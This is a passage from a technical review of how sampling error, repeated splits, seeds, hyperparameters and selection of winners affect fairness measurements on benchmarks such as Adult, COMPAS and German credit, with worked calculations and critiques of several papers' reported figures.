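They can calculate the error in the variance exactly. On average, the variance of the measured rates equals the variance of the true rates plus the groups' average squared standard error. Their correction subtracts an estimate of this added term and sets any negative result to zero. With 100 groups of 50, the added term is 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032, which accounts for all of the variance in the example above.

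Each bootstrap sample has the sampling error of the original test set plus new error from the resampling, so Lum and colleagues have to subtract roughly twice as much from the variance estimate. They checked this in 1,000 simulated datasets. When all groups had the same true accuracy, 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance without the second correction, but did more than 99% of the time with it. When true accuracy differed between groups, the intervals contained the true variance in 10% to 15% of datasets with no correction, 60% to 68% with one, and 93% to 95% with both.

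They then trained boosted trees on 70% of Adult and tested them on the rest. The smallest racial group made up 0.9% of the test set (about 130 people), and the oldest age group made up 0.1% (about 15 people). The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in TPR across both race and age. After the double correction, both intervals included zero, so the test set is too small to establish whether the TPRs differ.

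The correction applies to the variance, so it doesn't help a reader who has only the largest gap. In Narla's test on COMPAS, for instance, one group had a single member, so its selection rate had to be 0 or 1, which would be the lowest or highest of all the groups.

### The four-fifths rule on small samples

The disparate impact ratio also becomes unreliable in small samples, especially when selection rates are low. A 30% test split of German credit has 93 women and 207 men. Suppose the true ratio of women's approval rate to men's is 0.85, so the classifier passes the four-fifths rule. The table shows how often the measured ratio would still be below 0.8.

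| True approval rate, men | True approval rate, women | Test sets with a ratio below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 63.75% | 25% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 33% |
| 20% | 17% | 41% |

An approval rate of about 75% is realistic for German credit, because 70% of its borrowers have good credit. Even at that rate, a classifier that should pass the rule fails it on a quarter of test sets. A classifier with a true ratio of 0.75 and the same approval rate for men would wrongly score above 0.8 about as often.

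Low approval rates make the ratio less stable because the same error is larger relative to the rate. If the classifier's true approval rate is 20% for both sexes, about 19 of the 93 women in a typical test set get loans, and chance could easily move that number up or down by four or five. Studies that divide the smaller rate by the larger would find a ratio below 0.8 in more than a third of test sets, although the true ratio is 1. Jones and colleagues used a 20% approval rate for one of their main evaluations, though their test sets were larger than this one.

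A benchmark that uses 0.8 as a strict pass mark drops the federal guidelines' exception for small numbers where it matters most.

Limits on differences have the same problem. Ferrara and colleagues split COMPAS and Adult into training and test sets 20 times and checked whether each group's selection rate was within 0.1 of everyone else's. For one small group in COMPAS, the measured gap exceeded 0.1 in about half of the splits, but their statistical test never found a significant difference. Each split also used a new model, so the test cases were not the only source of variation. On Adult they found the reverse error, where a large group had a gap that was below 0.1 but statistically significant.

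Some groups are too small for any disadvantage to be statistically significant. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a classifier refuses half of the population, a group of ten needs at least nine refusals before the difference is significant. If it refuses 90%, a group needs at least 35 members for the difference to be significant, even if all of them are refused, because all 35 would be refused by chance about 2.5% of the time (0.9³⁵).

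### What happens in real small groups

Petersen, Ganz and colleagues encountered these limits with a dataset on young offenders in Catalonia. In *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023), they trained a model to predict whether a person would reoffend within five years, then resampled its test set 200 times. The model stayed fixed, so the results varied only because the test cases did. The test set had about 930 people, a fifth of the 4,652 in the dataset. They examined 41 overlapping groups defined by sex, age, area of origin and province, each with at least 100 people in the test set.

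The researchers measured how well the model ranked people by risk and how accurate its probabilities were. Even with a minimum group size of 100, they found reliable statements about fairness "near-impossible". Their second dataset, on depression, had a test set of about 160,000 people and a minimum group size of 2,000. There they could establish real differences between groups, with AUCs ranging from 0.60 to 0.75.

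Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues (2023), in *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, found that gaps between men and women changed sign from sample to sample. They drew 50 samples at each of four sizes from a collection of about 400,000 short biographies and trained a language model on 70% of each sample to predict people's occupations. In samples of 10,000, the true positive rate for surgeons was usually lower for women, but in some samples it was lower for men. Each of these samples contained 51 women surgeons, so only about 15 would have been in the test set. The training data also differed between samples, so some of the variation came from differences between the trained models.

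A rate computed on a small cell can also take only a few values, as with the five successful candidates in Ricci's smaller group. Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, call this effect jaggedness. Adding or removing one person changes the set of possible values, which can abruptly shift the distribution of a fairness measure. Some measures can also be undefined. For example, a group has no TPR if nobody in its test cases repaid.

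Briscoe and colleagues drew a million random samples of each size from 5 to 150 from racial groups in COMPAS and in the census income data. They report significant "sample-size-induced bias" below 50 people and a negligible amount at around 100. By "bias" they mean systematic shifts that come from counting small whole numbers. Ordinary sampling error remains after those shifts have gone, so the result does not show that 100 people are enough. With 100 people in each of two cells and a TPR of 0.85, the gap still has a 95% margin of ±0.10.

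Their remedy is to give a small group a few imaginary cases that are distributed like the real cases in all the other groups. This reduced the average squared error of every measure they tested. But it also makes the group look more like the others, which shrinks the gap being measured. With 50 real cases and 10 imaginary ones, a selection-rate gap of 0.12 becomes 0.10.

### How large a gap an audit can detect

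Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, compare gaps with the smallest ones their data could reveal. KAISEN is a procedure for auditing medical risk models, and they tested it on artificial patients with 16 diseases. Here a positive case is a patient who has the disease, and the TPR is the share of those patients that the model flags. For each attribute, they calculate the minimum detectable gap from the number of positive cases, n, in its smallest group:

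2.80 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / n).

The 0.3 is an assumed rate. The table shows some of their results, averaged over the diseases.

| Attribute | Equalized odds difference | Positive cases in smallest group | Minimum detectable gap | Diseases with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and insurance combined | 0.703 | 3 | 1.02 | Not tested |
| Race | 0.274 | 9 | 0.60 | 11 of 16 |
| Age | 0.113 | 30 | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |
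| Disability | 0.095 | 112 | 0.17 | 16 of 16 |
| Sex | 0.034 | 149 | 0.15 | 0 of 16 |

The age gap is larger than the disability gap but was never significant, because the smallest age group has so few positive cases. Roy and colleagues therefore do not call the model fair across age groups. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) likewise recommends treating such a group as unresolved. For race and insurance combined, the minimum detectable gap is greater than 1, the largest gap possible, so the formula implies that even a gap of 1 could go undetected. However, the normal approximation is poor with only three cases.

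The disability result shows that the formula is only a rough guide. The average gap was smaller than the formula's minimum for every disease, yet the gap was significant for all 16. The formula covers only the TPR and is calculated as if both groups were the size of the smaller one. The actual test also uses the FPR, which is based on the patients without the disease, who are more numerous.

Another table in *KAISEN* is inconsistent. For groups of 8,000, it lists a 73% chance of detecting a gap of 0.05 but a minimum detectable gap of 0.016. A test that detects a gap of 0.016 in 80% of cases would almost never miss one three times as large. At the assumed rate of 0.3, the 73% figure fits if about 1,100 of the 8,000 patients are positive cases. The minimum detectable gap would then be 0.054. Counting all 8,000 patients would make it 0.020. The 0.016 figure was evidently calculated without limiting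 the count to positive cases, so it is far too low for a gap in TPR. *KAISEN* also reports that 8,000 per group gives 80% power, but its power figures imply that about 9,500 are needed.

Other methods give much more pessimistic answers. Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, uses Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far an average can stray from its true value without assuming a normal distribution. The example is a language program that works out whom a pronoun refers to and is 5 percentage points more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes, such as those with a male doctor. For two equally large sets of sentences, a measured gap of δ excludes zero with 95% confidence if the total number of sentences satisfies

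n > 3.69 × (8 + 1.33δ) / δ².

Detecting a gap of δ = 0.05 would take more than 11,903 sentences, or 3.8 times the 3,160 in WinoBias, then the largest dataset of this kind. WinoBias would be large enough to detect only gaps of at least 0.0975.

This bound is safe but very conservative, partly because Ethayarajh assumes the largest possible variance. With the ordinary standard error, a measured gap of 0.05 would be significant with about 1,540 sentences, even at 50% accuracy, where the standard error is largest. A test set would need about 3,140 sentences to give an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size. WinoBias is just large enough to do so if its sentences are independent.

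## Why do results change when the same method is run again?

The standard error in the previous section covers only the variation from testing a finished classifier on new people. In a benchmark, each run usually starts from a new random split, so the training set also contains different people. Training may involve chance too, and two research teams using the same method rarely choose the same settings.

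Researchers can tell these sources apart by varying one and fixing the rest:

| Source of variation | What to change | What to keep fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Test people | The test cases | The trained classifier |
| Training people | The training cases | The test cases, seed and settings |
| Random seed | The number that starts the computer's random choices, such as the order of training cases | Both sets of people and the settings |
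| Settings and data preparation | One choice at a time, with several seeds for each option | Both sets of people |

If the test people are independent of the training, the variances add up:

variance between runs = variance from training + variance from test people.

The standard-error formula predicts how much results vary because of which people land in the test set, so any remaining variation comes from training. This assumes that the test set is drawn independently of the training set. Random splits of one dataset only roughly meet that condition, because nobody in the test set can also be in the training set.

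### Ten splits in the first large comparison

Friedler and colleagues changed the training and test people together, so the spread across their ten splits includes the effects of both. The part due to the test people can still be estimated. Splits of one dataset vary slightly less than fresh samples because they all draw on the same pool. With a third of the people in the test split, the standard deviation due to the test people is √(2/3) = 0.82 times the standard error.

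The table applies this to the disparate impact ratio, assuming a fixed classifier that approves 20% of each group on Adult, 60% on COMPAS, 75% on German credit and 47% on Ricci. The figures for Ricci are rough because its groups are so small.

| Dataset | Smaller group in test split | Standard deviation of ratio between splits | Typical distance from lowest to highest of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 3,300 | 0.035 | 0.11 |
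| COMPAS, race | 700 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| German credit, sex | 103 | 0.056 | 0.17 |
| Ricci, race | 17 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

If a method's ratio on Adult ranges over much more than 0.1, most of that variation must come from training. The variation that made Friedler and colleagues doubt the covariance method on Adult was therefore probably real brittleness. On German credit and Ricci, even a perfectly stable method would look erratic. If a method's ratio on German credit had a standard deviation of 0.08 between splits, the choice of people in the test set would account for about half of the variance. That would be a rough estimate, since a standard deviation calculated from ten splits is typically off by about a quarter.

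### Changing only the test people

Kamp, Li Zhao and Kutty, in *Robustness of Fairness*, isolated the first source of variation. They trained logistic regressions on 5,000 COMPAS defendants and on 600 borrowers from the corrected German credit data. They held back 1,150 defendants and 400 borrowers, then drew 800 bootstrap samples from each held-out set without retraining the models.

The true positive rate (TPR) on COMPAS here is the share of defendants with a new arrest whom the classifier predicted would be arrested again, compared between Black and white defendants. On German credit, it is the share of good borrowers whom the classifier approved, compared between younger and older people.

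| Classifier | Accuracy | Standard deviation | Absolute TPR gap, in points | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, ordinary | 62.2% | 1.5 | 21.7 | 4.5 |
| COMPAS, post-processed for equal TPRs | 58.7% | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| German credit, ordinary | 77.4% | 2.1 | 11.0 | 5.9 |
| German credit, post-processed for equal TPRs | 75.8% | 2.1 | 8.0 | 5.3 |

Kamp and colleagues conclude that the fairness measure is less robust than accuracy. Most of the difference arises because the fairness measure is calculated from fewer people. Accuracy on COMPAS uses all 1,150 people, while the TPR gap is calculated from about 355 Black and 180 white defendants with a new arrest. For groups of that size, the standard-error formula gives about 4.6 percentage points for the gap, almost exactly the same as the bootstrap estimate.

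The COMPAS gap also appears more stable after post-processing, mostly because it is reported as an absolute value. If the signed gap varied around zero with a standard deviation of 4.5 points, the absolute gap would average 3.6 points with a standard deviation of 2.7. The published figures are 3.5 and 2.5. Post-processing evidently closed the gap on the held-out data but did not make the measurement more precise.

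### Why more splits do not add people

Researchers often repeat the split to reduce noise, then divide the standard deviation between splits by the square root of the number of splits. This calculation is correct for independent samples, but splits of one dataset overlap. If each test split contains a third of the German credit dataset, any two share about 111 of their 333 people.

Ten test splits give about 670 decisions on women with good credit, but still on the same 201 women. However many splits the researchers run, the average for a fixed classifier can only approach the gap in the full dataset of 1,000, and those 1,000 people are themselves a sample. The variance of the average over k splits is

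variance of the gap in the full dataset + (variance between splits) / k.

Only the second term shrinks. With a TPR of 0.85 for both sexes, the standard errors on German credit are:

| Number of splits | Standard deviation between splits, divided by √k | Actual standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.052 |
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.033 |
| 50 | 0.006 | 0.030 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.030 |

Ten splits are clearly better than one because they use more of the dataset. Further splits add almost nothing, but the uncertainty calculated with the usual formula keeps shrinking. At 100 splits, it is a seventh of the actual uncertainty.

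Ten-fold cross-validation has the same limit. Its ten test sets don't overlap, but repeating the procedure ten times tests each person ten times. Any two training sets within one run share eight-ninths of their records, so the spread between folds also understates how much the classifier would change if it were trained on entirely different people.

### Fairness that does not carry over

Agrawal and colleagues ran ten rounds of ten-fold cross-validation in each of their nine experiments, which produced the many reversals in fairness described earlier. In four experiments, none of their three methods reached parity on new data. The equalized-odds method changed almost nothing on COMPAS, even though they measured fairness there by the false positive rate, one of the two rates the method aims to equalise.

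Variation between folds is harder to interpret because each fold changes both the training set and the test set. On German credit, each fold has 100 test cases, and the fairness measure was the share of refused applicants who would have repaid. If the classifier refuses a fifth of applicants, the rates for the two groups are based on about 20 people in total, so they can vary widely between folds even without overfitting.

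Agrawal and colleagues explain the scatter as a trade-off between bias and variance, in which a fairness constraint removes bias but necessarily adds variance. Their theorem concerns a score that combines error and unfairness:

score = λ × error rate + (1 − λ) × fairness gap.

They derive how far this score, measured on a sample, varies around its true value. The contribution from the fairness gap includes a term for each group,

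(1 − λ)² × σ² / π,

where σ² is the variance of the relevant decision within the group and π is the group's share of the population. Giving fairness more weight makes the score noisier, and so does a rare group. When λ is zero and the measure is the gap in selection rates, dividing the sum of these terms by the sample size gives the square of the ordinary standard error.

But the theorem assumes a fixed classifier, so it describes how precisely a test set measures fairness. It can't show whether fairness constraints make training less stable. It also requires a fairness penalty with a well-defined slope, and the absolute gap has none at zero, where a successful method should end up.

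Agrawal and colleagues confirmed on 20,000 simulated cases that fairness estimates vary more when a group is rare. They describe the standard deviation as proportional to 1/π, where π is the group's share of the data, but in their formula the variance is proportional to 1/π, so the standard deviation is proportional to 1/√π. If a group's share falls to a quarter of what it was, the standard deviation doubles instead of quadrupling.

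They also tried weaker versions of each method, for instance by moving the reweighing weights only part of the way from 1 to their full values. In 12 of 27 combinations of method and experiment, a weaker version produced fairer results on new data than the full one. This is useful for practitioners to know, but picking the best of several strengths on noisy splits would produce some such results by luck.

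### Retraining on different people

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, looked at individuals. They kept the test split fixed, drew 101 bootstrap samples from the training data, and trained a classifier on each. For each test person they then calculated self-consistency, the probability that two of these classifiers agree. If B₀ of the B classifiers predict one class and B₁ the other, it is

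1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

A person scores 1 if the classifiers all make the same prediction for them, and about 0.5 if the classifiers split evenly. With random forests on COMPAS, about half of the people in the test set scored below 0.7, and for nearly a quarter the classifiers split almost evenly. Most people in Adult scored above 0.9.

In *An Epistemic and Aleatoric Decomposition of Arbitrariness*, Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues (2025) separate two causes of low consistency. Suppose three classifiers give one loan applicant scores of 0.20, 0.85 and 0.90, and another applicant 0.49, 0.51 and 0.52. With a threshold of 0.5, two of the three approve each applicant, but the classifiers disagree sharply about the first and agree that the second is a borderline case. Khan and colleagues retrained 200 models on random parts of the training data and found that more data reduced the instability caused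 by sharp disagreement but not the instability in borderline cases. Some of the arbitrary predictions on COMPAS may therefore remain however many defendants researchers add.

Cooper and colleagues propose an ensemble that predicts by majority vote but abstains for people whose self-consistency is below 0.75. This means that at least 87 of its 101 classifiers must agree for it to make a prediction. They also tested a larger version in which each of the 101 classifiers is itself a majority vote of many models. These classifiers agree more often, so the larger version abstains less.

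On COMPAS, the simple ensemble of random forests abstained for about 54% of people and the larger one for about 11%. Error rates fell, partly because the ensembles abstained on hard cases. The simple ensemble had an error rate of 23% on the non-white defendants it classified, compared with 37% for the average single forest on all non-white defendants.

In each of this study's ten splits, Cooper and colleagues averaged the results of 101 logistic regressions, which removes much of the variation from training. The share of people predicted to have a new arrest still varied between splits, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points for white defendants and 1.2 for other defendants. If each test set held 30% of the data, the random choice of people for the test set would by itself produce almost exactly those figures.

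### Do the gaps disappear?

Cooper and colleagues also report that most benchmarks are close to fair once variance is dealt with, even without a fairness method, and that the larger gaps in earlier papers come from relying on a few unstable models. For logistic regression on COMPAS, they find that the false positive rates for white and non-white defendants differ by only 2 to 3 percentage points.

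The paper's published tables don't support this claim. The paper defines the false positive rate in the usual way, as a share of the people whose true label is negative. But in the tables, the false positive and false negative rates add up to the overall error rate, as they would if both were shares of the whole group. Dividing by the whole group would make both rates smaller and mix in differences in base rates.

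Readers can calculate the usual rates from the other columns. The average logistic regression predicted a new arrest for 30.8% of white defendants. It wrongly predicted one for 12.6% of all white defendants and missed one for another 20.7%. The share with a new arrest is therefore 30.8 − 12.6 + 20.7 = 38.9%, which matches the 39% in the dataset. The other 61.1% had no new arrest, and the model wrongly predicted one for 12.6 / 61.1 = 21% of them. The same rate for non-white defendants is 29%.

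The next table repeats this calculation for several tasks with logistic regression, using the larger ensemble. All gaps are in percentage points.

| Task and error | Published gap, single models | Published gap, ensemble | Usual gap, single models | Usual gap, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race: wrongly predicting an arrest | 2.1 | 1.8 | 8 | 7 |
| COMPAS, race: missing an arrest | 2.4 | 2.8 | 16 | 18 |
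| California incomes, race: missing a high income | 0.0 | 0.1 | 6 | 7 |
| New York mortgages, race: predicting approval for a rejected applicant | 0.2 | 0.1 | 16 | 16 |
| Adult, sex: missing a high income | 6.7 (men worse off) | 6.6 (men worse off) | 10 (women worse off) | 10 (women worse off) |

The gaps are substantial when measured in the usual way, and the ensemble hardly changes them. On Adult, even the direction reverses. Small samples can't explain the gaps in the California and New York data, which have 195,665 and 244,107 rows. Gaps in selection rates, which don't have this problem with denominators, also persist. On COMPAS, that gap was 14.5 points for the average single logistic regression and 15.6 for the larger ensemble.

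The resampled tests by Kamp and colleagues support the same conclusion. The TPR gap they measured on COMPAS was almost five standard deviations from zero, so test-set noise can't explain it.

Cooper and colleagues interpret their German credit results as statistical equivalence between men and women. They sensibly removed everyone with the ambiguous sex code, but this left 690 people, only 92 of them women. With a 30% test split, each test would include about 28 women, far too few to establish equivalence.

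Abstaining also leaves some people without a decision. On Adult, the simple ensemble of random forests abstained for 28% of men and 11% of women. Khan and colleagues object that abstention only moves the arbitrariness elsewhere, since someone still has to decide those cases. In *Conformal Prediction and the Many-Worlds of Fairness*, Broden, Simson and Kern (2026) report that on another benchmark, FairlyUncertain, disparities between groups remained even when abstaining reduced overall errors.

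The evidence about individuals is much stronger than the evidence about group gaps. Retraining on a slightly different set of people changes many decisions, and a single accuracy or fairness figure doesn't show this.

### Seeds and settings

Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Different Horses for Different Courses*, reran the seven in-processing methods from *FFB* on its tabular data. They varied the seed and the strength of the fairness setting, as *FFB* had done. They also varied three hyperparameters, which are settings that researchers choose before training: the network's architecture, the learning rate (how far each training step changes the network) and the batch size (how many cases the network processes per step).

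On the Adult dataset, HSIC looked best with the settings from *FFB*, but with other settings, two other methods did as well or better. With large batches and a high learning rate, most of the usually successful methods failed to train properly, while adversarial debiasing, which had done poorly in *FFB*, gave good fairness scores. Running ten seeds with the same settings would not reveal these differences, even if results varied little between seeds.

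Small batches may explain why HSIC did less well on COMPAS and German credit. The method calculates HSIC by comparing pairs of people within a batch. The standard setup for these two datasets uses small batches, which contain few pairs, so the estimate is poor.

Ganesh and colleagues then kept only the runs on each method's Pareto frontier. Several methods were competitive on almost every dataset, and all seven were competitive on German credit. This supports their argument that tuning can matter as much as the choice of method, but a frontier drawn from many runs also includes the luckiest ones. The German credit result is especially weak evidence that the methods are equally good, because the standard error of a selection-rate gap is about 0.05 on a 30% test split of that dataset.

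They also counted the people whose prediction changed at least once among models of similar accuracy. For the ordinary network, this was 17% of people on Adult, 55% on German credit and 93% on COMPAS. On Adult, the fairness methods raised the share to between 28% and 47%. This measure is much stricter than self-consistency, because one differing prediction is enough to count a person, and adding models can only increase the total.

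### Following many choices at once

A multiverse analysis runs every combination of a set of reasonable choices and examines the range of results. Psychologists developed the approach after many published findings failed to replicate. Broden and colleagues applied it to predicting long-term unemployment from German administrative records. They combined three training sizes, three training periods, five lists of excluded features, two ways of handling non-German people in the training data, two ways of scaling the features and five types of model. They tested all 900 resulting pipelines on the same 89,710 cases from 2016.

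One study used conformal prediction to examine uncertainty instead of the usual fairness gaps. This technique gives each person a set of possible outcomes and uses separate calibration data to make the set contain the true outcome about 90% of the time overall. The set has one outcome when the model is confident and may have two when it is uncertain. The 90% rate isn't guaranteed within each group. In the median pipeline, the sets contained the true outcome for 92.7% of non-German men but only 88.6% of non-German women, and both figures varied widely between pipelines.

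Test-set noise is a poor explanation for that variation. All 900 pipelines used the same test set, and even a group of 2,000 people would give a standard error of only 0.7 points.

Broden and colleagues then divided the variance in the average size of these sets between the choices. When the task was to predict whether someone would be unemployed for more than a year, the largest shares were:

| Choice | Share of variance |
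|---|---|
| Type of model | 31% |
| Scaling of features | 19% |
| Training size | 18% |
| Combination of model and scaling | 17% |

Repeating the analysis with five different seeds and data splits gave nearly the same shares. But the shares depend on which options the researchers include. For example, training sizes ranged from 1,000 to 25,000, and a narrower range would have made size look less important.

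The shares also apply to uncertainty, and fairness gaps may depend on other choices. An earlier multiverse analysis by Simson, Pfisterer and Kern studied fairness directly. Broden and colleagues report that two of the most influential choices in that analysis were the threshold for a positive decision and how the data were split into training and test sets.

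## Can the ranking of methods be trusted?

The ranking depends on the differences between methods, and each difference has a standard error. If researchers score two methods on the same people, this error can be much smaller than the standard errors of the methods' separate fairness gaps suggest. But when they compare many methods, one will come first even if all are equally fair, and its measured gap will then be smaller than its true gap.

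### Two methods on the same people

Suppose the bank in the loan example doubles the size of its test set to 600 borrowers, and every count doubles too. Among borrowers who repaid, the ordinary classifier approves 192 of 240 men and 70 of 100 women, a TPR gap of 0.10. The bank has two alternatives, a separate threshold for women (chosen on other data) and a newly trained model. Each approves 192 of these men and 80 of these women, so its gap is zero.

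The 95% interval for the ordinary classifier's gap runs from just below zero to 0.20. For either alternative it runs from −0.09 to 0.09. These intervals overlap, but they don't settle whether the gaps differ, because a person whom both methods classify alike adds nothing to the difference. Chouldechova and G'Sell (2017), in *Fairer and more accurate, but for whom?*, prove this for gaps in FPR, and the same argument covers TPRs and selection rates. The variance of the difference between two methods' gaps is

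(d₁ − c₁²)/n₁ + (d₂ − c₂²)/n₂.

For each group's cell, n is the number of people, d is the share whom the two methods classify differently, and c is the change in the rate. The separate threshold approves ten more women and refuses nobody whom the ordinary classifier approved. Suppose the new model instead approves 20 women whom the ordinary classifier refused, refuses ten women whom the ordinary classifier approved, and reverses 48 decisions among the men, 24 in each direction.

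| Alternative | Changed decisions, women | Changed decisions, men | Reduction in gap | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate threshold | 10 of 100 | 0 of 240 | 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| New model | 30 of 100 | 48 of 240 | 0.10 | 0.061 | −0.02 to 0.22 |

The separate threshold clearly narrows the gap, but the new model may not. A table of rates and intervals would look the same for both, so readers also need to know how many decisions changed. Treating the two methods' results as independent would give a standard error of 0.071 in both cases.

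Methods with similar accuracy can disagree about many people. Chouldechova and G'Sell compared the COMPAS score with a simple rule based on the number of prior offences. The two methods had accuracies of 66% and 64% but disagreed on 32% of 6,150 defendants. Two unrelated rules that flagged the same shares of people would have disagreed on 48%. Pairing would help here, but much less than when one method only moves a threshold.

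*Differential Parity* (2021) illustrates the loss of statistical power with ratings of facial attractiveness. A paired comparison of two raters' scores detected a relative bias that an unpaired comparison missed.

Researchers still often use unpaired tests. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025), for example, follows earlier software engineering studies in using the Mann-Whitney test, which treats two methods' runs as unrelated samples. If both methods use the same splits, this test can miss a real difference. But overlap between the splits makes p-values too small, so it is hard to tell which error is larger.

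Separate intervals for each method have a similar limitation. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) reports 216 bootstrap intervals for the rates of individual groups under different fairness methods. One interval, for a group of 42 people, runs from 0.44 to 0.88. Such an interval shows how uncertain a rate is, but not whether one method does better than another.

### A paired comparison with five seeds

El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, reported paired intervals for a language model that predicts which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a case involves. They trained it with and without a penalty meant to weaken stereotypes, using five seeds, and tested every version on the same 1,000 judgments. They resampled these judgments 10,000 times and calculated both models' gaps each time.

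Each judgment's group depends on whether the text contains certain words about ethnicity or gender, which is only a rough proxy for the people involved. The table shows selection-rate gaps for Article 6, the right to a fair trial, with one seed and 95% intervals.

| Words used to define groups | Gap without penalty | Gap with penalty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity (136 and 864 judgments) | 0.319 (0.258 to 0.377) | 0.260 (0.200 to 0.318) | −0.059 (−0.099 to −0.019) |
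| Gender (931 and 69 judgments) | 0.318 (0.199 to 0.430) | 0.295 (0.175 to 0.412) | −0.023 (−0.100 to 0.050) |

The separate intervals overlap in both rows, but only the change for ethnicity is clear, not the change for gender. The interval widths imply a correlation of about 0.8 between the two models' errors, so pairing roughly halves the width of the interval for the change.

The clear result for ethnicity was not consistent across seeds. The reduction exceeded 0.05, the threshold El Kacemi and colleagues had set in advance for practical importance, but the Article 6 interval excluded zero with only two of the five seeds. Across the seven articles with enough cases, six of 35 intervals for ethnicity and seven of 35 for gender excluded zero, with no consistent direction.

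If the two models had identical gaps every time, only about two of 35 intervals should exclude zero. More than that did, but the paired bootstrap keeps both trained models fixed, so it tests only whether those two models differ. The excess therefore isn't evidence that the penalty works, because separately trained models can differ for reasons unrelated to it. The penalty had no useful effect on fairness. Averaged over the seeds and the seven articles, the gap fell from 0.119 to 0.117 for ethnicity and rose from 0.149 to 0.156 for gender.

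### The best of many

*Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023) explains the effect of picking a winner using classifiers that guess coin flips. One such classifier has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of getting at least 18 of 20 flips right. Among 1,000 independent ones, the chance that at least one does so is 18%, but a classifier that does is still expected to get only 50% of the next 20 flips right.

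Fairness scores on a small test set work the same way. Suppose ten methods all have a true TPR gap of zero, with independent errors and the standard error of 0.055 found earlier for German credit. The smallest absolute gap measured would be near 0.01 and the largest near 0.10. A paper could report that the best method had a tenth of the worst method's unfairness, even though both would average an absolute gap of 0.04 on new test sets.

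Real methods are scored on the same people, so their errors are correlated. If every pair has correlation ρ, the spread of the signed gaps is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.8, as in the human rights example, the average distance between the lowest and highest signed gaps falls from 0.17 to 0.08. The smallest absolute gap would then be near 0.02 and the largest near 0.08. The spread of the absolute gaps shrinks less because the shared error can move all ten methods away from zero. Correlation therefore makes the ranking more reliable but doesn't make the overall level of the gaps more accurate.

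Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, found that 66 image classifiers tested on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, tended to make errors on the same images. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6. The researchers argue that this similarity helps explain why years of reusing the same test images have done little harm.

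ImageNet's size also helps. With 50,000 test images, researchers could test about 257,000 models of typical accuracy and still have a 95% chance that every measured accuracy was within one percentage point of the truth. This figure comes from a standard bound that ignores similarity between models. A cell of 60 women is too small to give a comparable guarantee.

### More measures, datasets and settings

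Testing ten methods on four measures and three datasets gives 120 comparisons with the ordinary classifier. At the 5% level, six will be significant on average even if no method has any effect. Correlation between the comparisons doesn't change that average, but it makes false findings cluster, so one study may have none and another a dozen.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 120 tests, a difference must be 3.5 standard errors from zero to count as significant, instead of 1.96. For an 80% chance of detection, the true difference must be about 4.4 standard errors instead of 2.8. A small test set that could barely detect a large effect in one planned comparison will usually miss it after this correction.

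Tuning adds another form of selection. Suppose again that the true gap is zero, the standard error is 0.055 and the errors are independent. The smallest of five measured gaps would average about 0.01, and the smallest of 50 about 0.001. A researcher who tries 50 settings of a new method and five of an old one, then reports each method's best test result, gives the new method an advantage that comes only from trying more settings. Choosing the settings on separate validation data avoids this.

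Testing on more datasets can make a ranking more convincing. If ten methods are equally good, a method chosen in advance has a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming first on each of four independent datasets. The unstable rankings that Simson and colleagues found across their 136 scenarios may partly reflect real differences between datasets, but luck alone would reorder the methods on small datasets.

### The winners' tables in an early comparison

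Jones and colleagues averaged most of their results over repetitions. However, two of their tables list the most accurate models with a disparate impact ratio above 0.8 on both training and test data, and the figures there come from each model's most accurate repetition.

Reweighing with boosted trees won on German credit at a threshold of 0.5, with an accuracy of 0.76 and a ratio of 0.87. Each of the five repetitions tested on 500 borrowers. The choice of test borrowers alone makes accuracy vary between splits, with a standard deviation of about 0.014, so the best of five results would be about 0.016 above the average. If all 21 fairness-aware pipelines had been equally accurate, with independent errors, the best of their 105 results would have been about 0.035 above their true accuracy.

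The models' errors were correlated and not every model passed the 0.8 mark, so a reasonable guess is that selection inflated the winner's accuracy by 0.02 to 0.03. Approving every applicant in the German credit data would give an accuracy of 0.70 and a ratio of 1. So selection could account for a third to a half of the winner's advantage over approving everyone.

Requiring classifiers to reach a pass mark of 0.8 is a second form of selection. A fixed classifier that approves 80% of the men in the full German credit dataset and has a ratio of 0.78 would pass on about 30% of such test splits, and would have about an 80% chance of passing on at least one of five. Requiring a pass on the training data as well doesn't always help, because boosted trees can closely reproduce their training labels, which in this dataset already pass with a ratio of about 0.90.

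Seven of the 16 winners have a test ratio of 0.80 or 0.81, as one would expect when the winner is the most accurate model with a ratio of at least 0.8. Many of these models could fall below 0.8 on new people. For example, the German credit winner at a 20% approval rate has a ratio of 0.80, with a standard error of about 0.17 for a new test set of the same size.

The figures for Adult are much more reliable. Each test split had about 39,000 people, so when the best of three repetitions is picked, chance differences in who was tested add less than 0.001 to accuracy. On the Titanic data, the accuracy loss of 0.13 or 0.16 is too large for this selection to explain. The averaged results also remain valid, including the finding that most ordinary classifiers fell short of 0.8.

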